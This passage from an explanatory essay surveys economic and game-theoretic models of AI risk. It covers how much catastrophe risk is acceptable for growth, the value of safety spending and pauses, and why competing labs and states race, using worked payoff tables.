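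With halved mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the medical gains would also lengthen the lives of future generations. The result depends heavily on what would happen otherwise. If safer AI could halve mortality anyway, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of only about 0.35 percent.

Part of the effect comes from population size. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster, and his planner counts each additional person as a full gain. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tries other ways of valuing a larger population. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when every extra person counts equally, 36 percent when welfare depends on the logarithm of population, and 8 percent in a version that gives still less weight to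 extra people.

The 36 percent figure has a technical problem because harsimony sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people alive now add nothing to welfare in the calculation. The wide range still rightly shows that the acceptable risk depends partly on whether creating more happy people is as good as helping those who already exist, which economics can't settle.

### Waiting for a safer version

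In Jones's model, the planner must use AI now or never. Houlden adds two alternatives, the first of which is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. People then no longer need a dangerous AI to become richer, so it is best to run it for less time. With almost log utility, 10 percent annual growth from AI and a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe, the optimal duration drops from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

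He then considers a pause to make the AI safer. He assumes that AI would bring 30 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly hazard, and that a six-month pause would cut the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause makes things worse in most of his cases because it delays the growth. It helps only when people have low risk aversion and either discount the future little or get the larger cut in hazard. The best result raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while the losses are around 0.4 percent.

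When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the original results again favoured no pause in many cases. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had returned answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases where the original results showed none, which weakens any claim that the model supports going ahead at once.

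Jones's welfare formula can be used for a similar calculation, again with a gamma of 2. Suppose AI would bring 10 percent growth and halve mortality, but carry a 10 percent risk of extinction. Using it now gives expected welfare of 412.2. Waiting ten years and then using a version with a 5 percent risk gives 412.6, so the two choices are almost equally good. A ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about half or more. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also treats the decision as a question of timing.

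### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Somebody has to pay for work on AI safety, because safety doesn't improve with time alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much that work is worth. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

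In his main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. His March 2025 draft concludes that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

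The 15.8 percent figure conflicts with another number in the draft. Jones values removing all of the half of the risk that can be removed at 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost 158 percent. The draft's calculation appears to include the lost consumption for only one of the ten years. With all ten included, spending nothing is best in the main case. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

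The case for heavy spending is therefore weaker than the draft suggests if the risk is 1 percent, but still strong if it is several times higher. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The least certain number is how much the spending would reduce the risk, since nobody has ever spent even 1 percent of GDP on making AI safer. Small projects with a good chance of success could be worth funding at any of these risk levels, because the first few billion dollars may achieve much more per dollar than the programme as a whole.

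### Whether slower growth is safer

In Jones's models, AI is the only source of extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world without new technology would also be at risk. They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with existing technologies such as nuclear weapons, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones. If state risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 37 percent. If later technology would remove this risk, faster progress would shorten people's exposure to it.

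Growth can also make people willing to pay more for safety, for the same reason it raises the value of a year of life. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, risk first rises as technology becomes more dangerous, then falls as richer societies give up more consumption to protect themselves. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve. In the main version of their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if gamma is above 1.

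In one simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year today and the chance of long-run survival is 65 percent. A sudden leap of ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years. If AI produced the leap, a one-time risk from AI of more than about 1.1 percent would outweigh the benefit. Even on these assumptions, reducing the danger from other technologies justifies only a small risk from AI.

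An objection to the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, described in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, is that the worst dangers probably come from new technology rather than higher consumption. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, but it still assumes that a society can lower the risk by keeping consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. If such spending could not lower the risk from some future weapon, getting richer would not bring safety.

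The effect of speed on transition risk is less clear. If each new technology carries a fixed danger, as in Jones's models, developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never developing it would avoid it. Speed adds to the risk if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one at a time. This could happen with AI if a company released a new model before researchers had understood the last one.

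In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may be high. But they also explain, in a passage of the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation adds to the danger. Neither version shows that AI in particular should advance faster. The argument for speed is strongest when protective technologies advance along with dangerous ones, so speeding up vaccines is much safer than speeding up tools that could also help someone design a virus.

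Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond well, and they warn that bad policy could reverse their result. Growth makes safety easier to afford, but somebody still has to choose to pay for it. A developer that spends an extra six months on safety bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people, including its rivals.

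## Why rivals race when all would gain from slowing down

Competing developers go faster than they would if they chose their speed together, because the first to arrive wins a prize and each developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

In an invented example, two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth 100. Either can skip a month of safety tests. If only one does, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent. Each lab that skips the tests adds a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows the first lab's expected winnings in each case.

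| | Rival runs the tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| First lab runs the tests | 50 | 38 |
| First lab skips the tests | 57 | 45 |

The first lab does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both skip them and each can expect 45 instead of 50. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If only the first lab skips the tests, it gains 7 and its rival loses 12. The first lab's better odds of winning add 10 to its payoff and take 10 from the rival's. The danger lowers the first lab's payoff by 3 and the rival's by 2, a combined loss of 5. Neither lab's payoff includes the harm to people outside the race.

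### How much safety teams give up to win

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

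A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, so 1 − *e* is the loser's share of the winner's payoff. The number *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, where *s* is the safety level everyone has chosen. But with *n* teams, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, by *x*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

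*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses full safety. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because differences in skill then decide most races and a team gains little by lowering its safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster.

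| Teams | μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely if neither knows where it stands in the race, but only part of it if they know more. The danger is always lowest when teams don't know this, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks.

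It is less clear whether teams should know each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team can win only if every other team is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind. If capability matters a lot, close races are more common than races between weak teams, so public information is more dangerous (the bottom row). If capability matters less (a low μ) and there is less enmity, public information is safer (the second row).

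Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about where they stood relative to one another, because nobody could tell which approach would work. Developers that now compare their models on the same public tests know much more.

### When a small lead decides the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. With two states in the race, the leader's chance of winning is

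1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if it is 6, and 99 percent if it is 50.

In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6 and safer when *m* is below that. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut safety if a tiny lead wins, but that reason weakens quickly as luck matters more. Two states that know they are far apart compete less, and once luck matters enough, this benefit outweighs the danger from close races. The earlier warning about information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead is decisive.

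Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that it was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had only 4.

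The missile case fits the model less well after that. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so learning that it had a large lead did not make it stop building them. Building more of an existing weapon is different from racing to invent one, but if public information had a strong calming effect, it should have been visible here.

Outside assessments of AI companies can lead rivals to take either more or fewer risks. For example, METR found that Anthropic had sped up, which gave rivals information about how far ahead Anthropic might get. In the model, a rival far behind would respond by taking fewer risks, while a close rival would take more.

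### Racing for something with negative expected value

More competitors also make the race more dangerous in a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In this model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

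They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

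Suppose, for example, that four equal firms race for a prize worth 100, and that AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm would lose 100.

| Situation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |
| The firm is certain to win | −20 |
| The firm is one of four equal racers | −50 |
| The firm drops out and the others continue | −60 |

Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none gains by dropping out alone. This could help explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to develop it. It also gives firms a selfish reason to support regulation, because a rule that binds everyone could raise their payoff from −50 to 0.

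In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, but above a critical number of firms, it makes a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three developers.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the stronger conclusion that even the threat of a much larger catastrophe would not slow the race. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

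That conclusion depends on whether a firm's own choice changes the danger. In the table, the risk stays at 60 percent when one firm drops out. If its leaving led the other three to cut fewer corners, and this lowered the risk to 45 percent, the firm could expect −45 outside the race and −50 inside it, so it would do better to leave. A larger catastrophe would give it more reason to leave.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may rush to deploy AI to get an early advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting makes sense for dangers such as a faulty medical chatbot, because firms can learn from a rival's mistake. It is much less useful when the first mistake could be a catastrophe that nobody survives.

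### When each firm would stop if the other did

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with these remarks and ask why coordination is hard. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both have stopped. If the rival has already stopped, a firm that is level with it should continue only while

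growth in profits from its own progress > hazard

A catastrophe would end all future profits, so a 10 percent risk of one cancels out a 10 percent rise in profits. Jones's planner would accept a risk of only about 1.7 percent a year for 10 percent growth, so even firms that coordinated perfectly could take much more risk than the public would want.

When the hazard is low, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. When it is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too, so they face a coordination problem. The two labs in the first example would face the same problem if skipping the tests added an 18 percent risk instead of 5 percent. If the rival ran the tests, the first lab could expect 50 by running them too and 49 by skipping them. If the rival skipped them, the first lab could expect 33 by running them and 34 by skipping them.

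The Davos remarks fit this description, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer a joint pause to a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, a company would keep going even after its rivals had verifiably stopped. Hassabis's answer suggests that his company would stop too, but he gave up nothing by saying so.

If the firms can see each other perfectly, they can coordinate on stopping. Once the hazard exceeds the growth in profits, a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. Competition still leads them to develop the technology further than they otherwise would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms that always split the market evenly would stop at a hazard of 0.3 per unit of time. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, they can continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

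### Slow detection and distrust

Rivals find it harder to coordinate when a firm takes time to notice that the other has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until a catastrophe happens.

Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops. A rational firm that stops could then lose its market without making anyone safer. The table applies their formulas to an example in which a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent per unit of time, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent, and firms discount the future at 10 percent. The column with a hazard of 1 uses their own parameters.

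| | Hazard of 1 | Hazard of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection delay that makes endless racing possible, if firms fully trust each other | over 15 | over 7 |
| Chance that the rival is rational below which firms always race forever, if detection takes 2 units on average | 9% | 38% |

If the unit of time is a year, firms that trusted each other could tolerate years of delay. But these hazards are enormous. A hazard of 1 means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a year, which gives firms a very strong reason to stop. At 0.6, only slightly above the growth in profits, firms need much more trust. Distrust therefore does the most damage when the danger is high enough to make a joint stop worthwhile but not high enough for each firm to risk stopping alone.

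Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. Two firms that both plan to stop today may each be tempted to continue until they have confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster confirmation strengthens this temptation because they lose little by waiting. At some levels of trust, improving monitoring therefore breaks an agreement to stop together at first, and cooperation returns only once monitoring is fast enough to make it worthwhile for one firm to stop before the other.

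The assumption that stopping is permanent matters a great deal. A real company that pauses can start again next month, so its rivals have to keep watching it. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could lead companies to stop earlier or to race for longer.

They also consider a case in which some danger remains after firms stop. Firms then compare the gain from continuing with the danger that continuing would add, because stopping can't remove the danger that already exists. A severe but constant risk would give them no reason to stop, and firms that already faced a high risk would have less to lose by continuing.

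### Gan's estimate of 18 months against 69

Gan (2026) quantifies the two forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a period that starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe from any lab's work would destroy the value of all three labs.

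In the model, slowing down lowers the danger because safety research continues during the delay. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept it.

| Reason to go faster | Hazard reduction needed under a common rule | Hazard reduction needed by a racing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier income is worth more | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Other labs bear two thirds of the danger | none | 0.50% |
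| Arriving earlier improves the odds of the prize | none | 7.5% |
| Total | 0.25% | 8.3% |

A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab delays them all equally, so no lab's odds of winning change. The rule also reflects the danger to all three labs. A racing lab will wait another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

| | Computing power used to improve capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
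|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, and he sets how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds so that labs in the model spend that share. With this setting, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a head start mattered half as much, the race would take 29 months instead of 18, and the risk would be 49 percent.

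The model's figure of 69 months depends on these choices and on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan chooses that speed to match another judgment in the AI Futures scenario, that strict safety rules would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research did not reduce the danger, extra months would only prolong it, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The comparison therefore shows how far competition could push labs under one set of assumptions, and does not forecast how long the period will last.

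How much the prize and the shared danger each contribute to the race depends on the assumed risk and on which force Gan removes first. The table shows how much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule disappears when the prize no longer depends on speed.

| Share of the gap due to the prize | Risk of 75% at full speed | Risk of 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the prize first | 91% | 69% |
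| Removing it after the shared danger | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives everything it gains from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Removing either force therefore slows the race a lot. On average, the prize matters more than the shared danger when the risk is 75 percent, but less when it is 25 percent.

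If the risk is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, however much a head start matters. The survey medians Jones cites, 5 and 10 percent, are below that limit. They aren't directly comparable with it, because Gan's figure assumes labs go at full speed. But anyone who thinks even a full-speed race carries only a 10 percent risk should not rely on his split.

Gan finds that both forces would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published.

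### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

People who think the race can't be stopped often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. Each side would then have such a strong reason to break a treaty that it could not last.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes this argument. In its model, two sides each decide whether to build an AI far more capable than people. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one builds and keeps control, it gains as much as the other side loses. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. If whoever builds it first loses control of it, both suffer a catastrophe. The table uses assumed payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for a catastrophe.

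| Chance of losing control | Neither builds | This side builds alone | The other side builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

At 5 percent, building is better whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, it is better to build only if the other side builds. This is a coordination game known as a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them help. The change happens at a probability of

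value of winning / (value of winning + cost of a catastrophe)

which is 10 percent here. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1 percent. Since Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* concludes that cooperation should be possible by their own estimates.

That shows a pause could hold, but not that one is likely. Racing is still a stable outcome in a stag hunt, and a little doubt about the other side may be enough to cause it. With the payoffs in the table and a 20 percent risk, a side should pause if it thinks the other is less than 56 percent likely to build. At a 12 percent risk, the threshold falls to 19 percent. Just above the crossover, the two games therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour unless each side can check what the other is doing.

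The payoffs also depend on how leaders judge them. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader who expects AI to defeat ageing might believe that winning would save them from dying and let them live far longer. That would raise the value of winning and make a prisoner's dilemma more likely, so hopes for medical advances could make the race harder to stop.

The race may not fit either game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest. Supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. If each developer adds its own danger, stopping can also be the best choice whatever the other side does. In the first example of the two labs, this happens once skipping the tests adds more than a 20 percent risk of catastrophe.

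### What a developer can achieve alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that stops alone gives up its chance of the prize, and its rivals still want to continue. It can reduce the danger by no longer adding to it, but a rule that binds everyone would reduce it much more. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

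Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that if a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. But a developer can't assume that others will follow its example. Gan finds that rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps without winning it. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times as large, and speed up if it is less than three times as large. With four labs, they slow down only if it is more than eight times as large. Gan's main case has three labs and a ratio of exactly three, so rivals barely react to a small slowdown.

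In a coordination game, it makes sense for a developer to stop first if rivals will soon notice and will probably follow. A promise to slow down gives rivals little reason to follow if they can't check it. They would have a better reason if the developer let outsiders measure how much computing power it used for training. If stopping is best whatever rivals do, the race is not a coordination game, and a developer should stop even if nobody follows.

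Rivals may also disagree about which game they are playing, because each acts on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose the payoffs are those in the last table, but one developer believes the risk is 5 percent and the other believes it is 20 percent. The first will build whatever the second does. Knowing this, the second does better by building too, though it would have paused if the first had done the same. The second can't change the first's decision by stopping first, but convincing evidence that the risk is above 10 percent could.

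## When larger gains weaken the incentive to race, and when they strengthen it

Larger gains from AI give each developer more to lose in a catastrophe, which weakens the incentive to race, but they may also give each more to gain from finishing first, which strengthens it. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on the loser's share, which is the second-place developer's payoff as a fraction of the winner's.

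### How the loser's share decides the race

In an invented example, two equally capable developers each choose to be careful or to race. There is no risk of catastrophe if both are careful, and each developer that races adds 10 percentage points to the risk, so the chance of survival is 90 percent if one races and 80 percent if both do. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, a developer that races alone wins, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one developer's expected payoff when winning is worth 1 and losing is worth *s*, the loser's share.

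| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | (1 + *s*) / 2 | 0.9 × *s* |
| Developer races | 0.9 | 0.8 × (1 + *s*) / 2 |

If the rival is careful, racing is the better choice exactly when 0.9 is more than (1 + *s*)/2, which means the loser's share, *s*, is below 0.8. The condition is the same if the rival races. So when *s* is below 0.8, both developers race, although each would expect 25 percent more if both were careful.

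If each racer adds a risk of *d*, the limit is 1 − 2*d*. At a risk of 1 percent, the limit is 0.98, so developers who think AI is fairly safe will race for almost any advantage. At a risk of 30 percent, the limit is 0.4.

Now suppose each developer starts with 1, and AI adds *V* to the winner and a fraction of *V* to the loser.

| Gain to winner (*V*) | Gain to loser | Winner ends with | Loser ends with | Loser's share | Better choice |
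|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2*V* | 1.1 | 1.02 | 0.93 | Care |
| 1 | 0.2*V* | 2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | Racing |
| 10 | 0.2*V* | 11 | 3 | 0.27 | Racing |
| 1 | 0.8*V* | 2 | 1.8 | 0.90 | Care |
| 10 | 0.8*V* | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | Care |

When the gain is small, most of what a developer could lose is what it already has, which doesn't depend on winning the race. As the gain grows, its unequal division matters more, and racing becomes the better choice once *V* exceeds one third. If the loser instead gets 0.8*V*, developing carefully is better no matter how large the gain is.

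*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, gives a similar rule for small cuts in safety. A cut benefits a developer only if the percentage fall in its chance of building safe AI, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is less than the fraction of value it would lose if its rival won. For example, if a cut lowers safety by 1 percent and raises the chance of winning by 5 percent, the ratio is 0.2. Against an equally safe rival, the cut then benefits the developer only if the loser's share is below 0.8.

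### Why abundance could make sharing cheap

These examples treat every dollar as equally valuable. The result changes under the bounded utility function in Jones's calculations, where a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c* and *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average. A winner who consumes 50 times today's average gets 6.98, and a loser who consumes 5 times today's average gets 6.80. The loser has a tenth of the winner's consumption but 97 percent of the wellbeing, so care is the better choice.

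Proceeding carefully is better than racing even if the loser gains nothing. Someone who stays at today's average has a wellbeing of 6, which is 86 percent of the winner's. Racing is better only if losing would push consumption below about 70 percent of today's level.

The result is weaker with log utility, where a year is worth 6 + ln *c*. The same loser then gets only 77 percent of the winner's wellbeing, so racing is the better choice. If the loser always gets a tenth of the winner's consumption, care becomes better than racing only when the winner consumes about 250 times today's average.

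The engineer Eric Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, uses this idea to argue for cooperation. He imagines two sides dividing a stock of resources. If the total grows by half and one side takes 90 percent, the other ends up much poorer than it began. If the total grows a thousandfold, the side left with 10 percent is still 200 times richer than before. Taking more than a fair share then adds little to wellbeing and risks a conflict that could destroy the gains. He uses the term "Paretotopia" for the range of outcomes in which every side gains a great deal.

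This argument depends largely on the risk of conflict. The last column below measures wellbeing by the logarithm of resources, on the assumption that a side whose grab fails keeps only what it has today.

| Growth in total resources | Each side's holding after an even split | Holdings if one side takes 90% | Chance of failure that makes grabbing a bad bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (today) | 0.5 | | |
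| 1.5 times | 0.75 | 1.35 and 0.15 | above 59% |
| 1,000 times | 500 | 900 and 100 | above 8% |

Drexler thinks governments will take such growth seriously only when they see it coming. He wants researchers and informal diplomats to prepare agreements beforehand, so that leaders have an alternative to conflict when their old assumptions fail.

The argument also holds only if leaders treat the whole expansion as one decision. A 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, acknowledges that a series of small decisions is different. Someone who earns $100,000 a year may care little whether AI raises that to $100 million or $200 million, but may care a good deal about that doubling once they have the $100 million.

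Companies mostly face the small decisions. A reader of the 2018 forum post suggested modelling the race as hundreds of rounds, in which slightly stronger AI brings in more money and power each time. Abundance gives a company little reason to slow down when it is deciding whether to release a model next month. The company is thinking about next quarter's customers, and its shareholders may value the tenth billion dollars of profit as much as the first.

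### What abundance cannot divide

Some of what rivals want does not grow with the economy. For example, only one country can be the most powerful, however rich the others become. In the example with consumption of 50 and 5, the loser is five times better off than today but controls only 9 percent of the two sides' resources. A government that cares about its relative position would consider that outcome a disaster, even though a consumer would welcome it.

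Drexler argues that AI could make everyone richer without changing their relative status. In one example, billionaires would build starships and the world's poorest people would have spacecraft that reach orbit. That might satisfy those now on top, but not a country that hopes to overtake them. The 2024 article also concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

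Security may be the hardest problem, because a rival can turn extra resources into weapons. Even weapons meant for defence can look threatening to the other side, which then builds more of its own. Drexler hopes AI will make it possible to build systems that can only defend, which would let both sides leave the arms race. Without such systems, the loser of the AI race could be rich and still unable to protect what it has. The 2024 article states that one side's greater resources need not threaten the other, but it does not show how.

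### The argument from lasting dominance

Supporters of racing fear that whoever comes second will never catch up. *Against racing to AGI* sets out their case before disputing it. They believe that developers can soon build AGI, and that it would greatly speed up research and production, and therefore military progress. A country that controlled AGI while others did not could then dominate the world, and each country's safety would depend on who built it first. Supporters also believe that at least one rival is racing or soon will be. They add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI down would slow their work too.

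Fear of domination can make racing the better choice even when AI would bring abundance. Suppose the loser normally gets 97 percent of the winner's wellbeing, as above, but the winner might instead dominate the loser and leave it as badly off as a catastrophe would. Racing becomes the better choice if the chance of domination is above about 18 percent. If domination were only as bad as living on half of today's average consumption, the chance would have to exceed two thirds. The incentive to race therefore depends heavily on what leaders think a victorious rival would do to them.

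*Against racing to AGI* argues that a small lead in AI may not be enough for dominance. Being 15 steps ahead of a rival might bring dominance even if being one step ahead would not. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast anyone can build them.

Large leads may also be hard to keep. A rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers, or steal the model. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most capable states. A country that expects to be dominated could sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, and then nobody would hold the advantage they had raced for.

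These replies lower the value of winning, but some of them make the world sound more dangerous. If models are easy to steal, the leader gains less, but powerful models also spread to people who may be less careful. Threatening to bomb a data centre could start a war. The case against dominance may also weaken as companies protect their models better, because the leader could then keep a lead that rivals can now erase.

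The paper's payoff tables show how its argument builds up. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Assumptions | Neither races | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing are right | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning also brings less dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation also brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

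In the third row, a country that expects its rival to hold back does equally well either way, and one that expects its rival to race does better by racing. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore favours racing. Only the last row gives a country a reason to hold back, so the argument depends on cooperation being worth more than winning alone.

*Against racing to AGI* replies that a rival won't necessarily race and that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. In 2025 it found little sign of a true race between states, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models were free to download. A country that raced because it feared a rival would do the same could therefore have caused that rival to race.

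The paper also considers deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. This might delay superintelligence, but better chips and methods would eventually let developers work without large, visible data centres. If cyberattacks stopped working, states could carry out the threat only with missiles. The paper leaves open whether deterrence is worth the risk and prefers agreements that outsiders can check and that punish cheating, for example with sanctions.

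### What makes rivals more likely to cooperate

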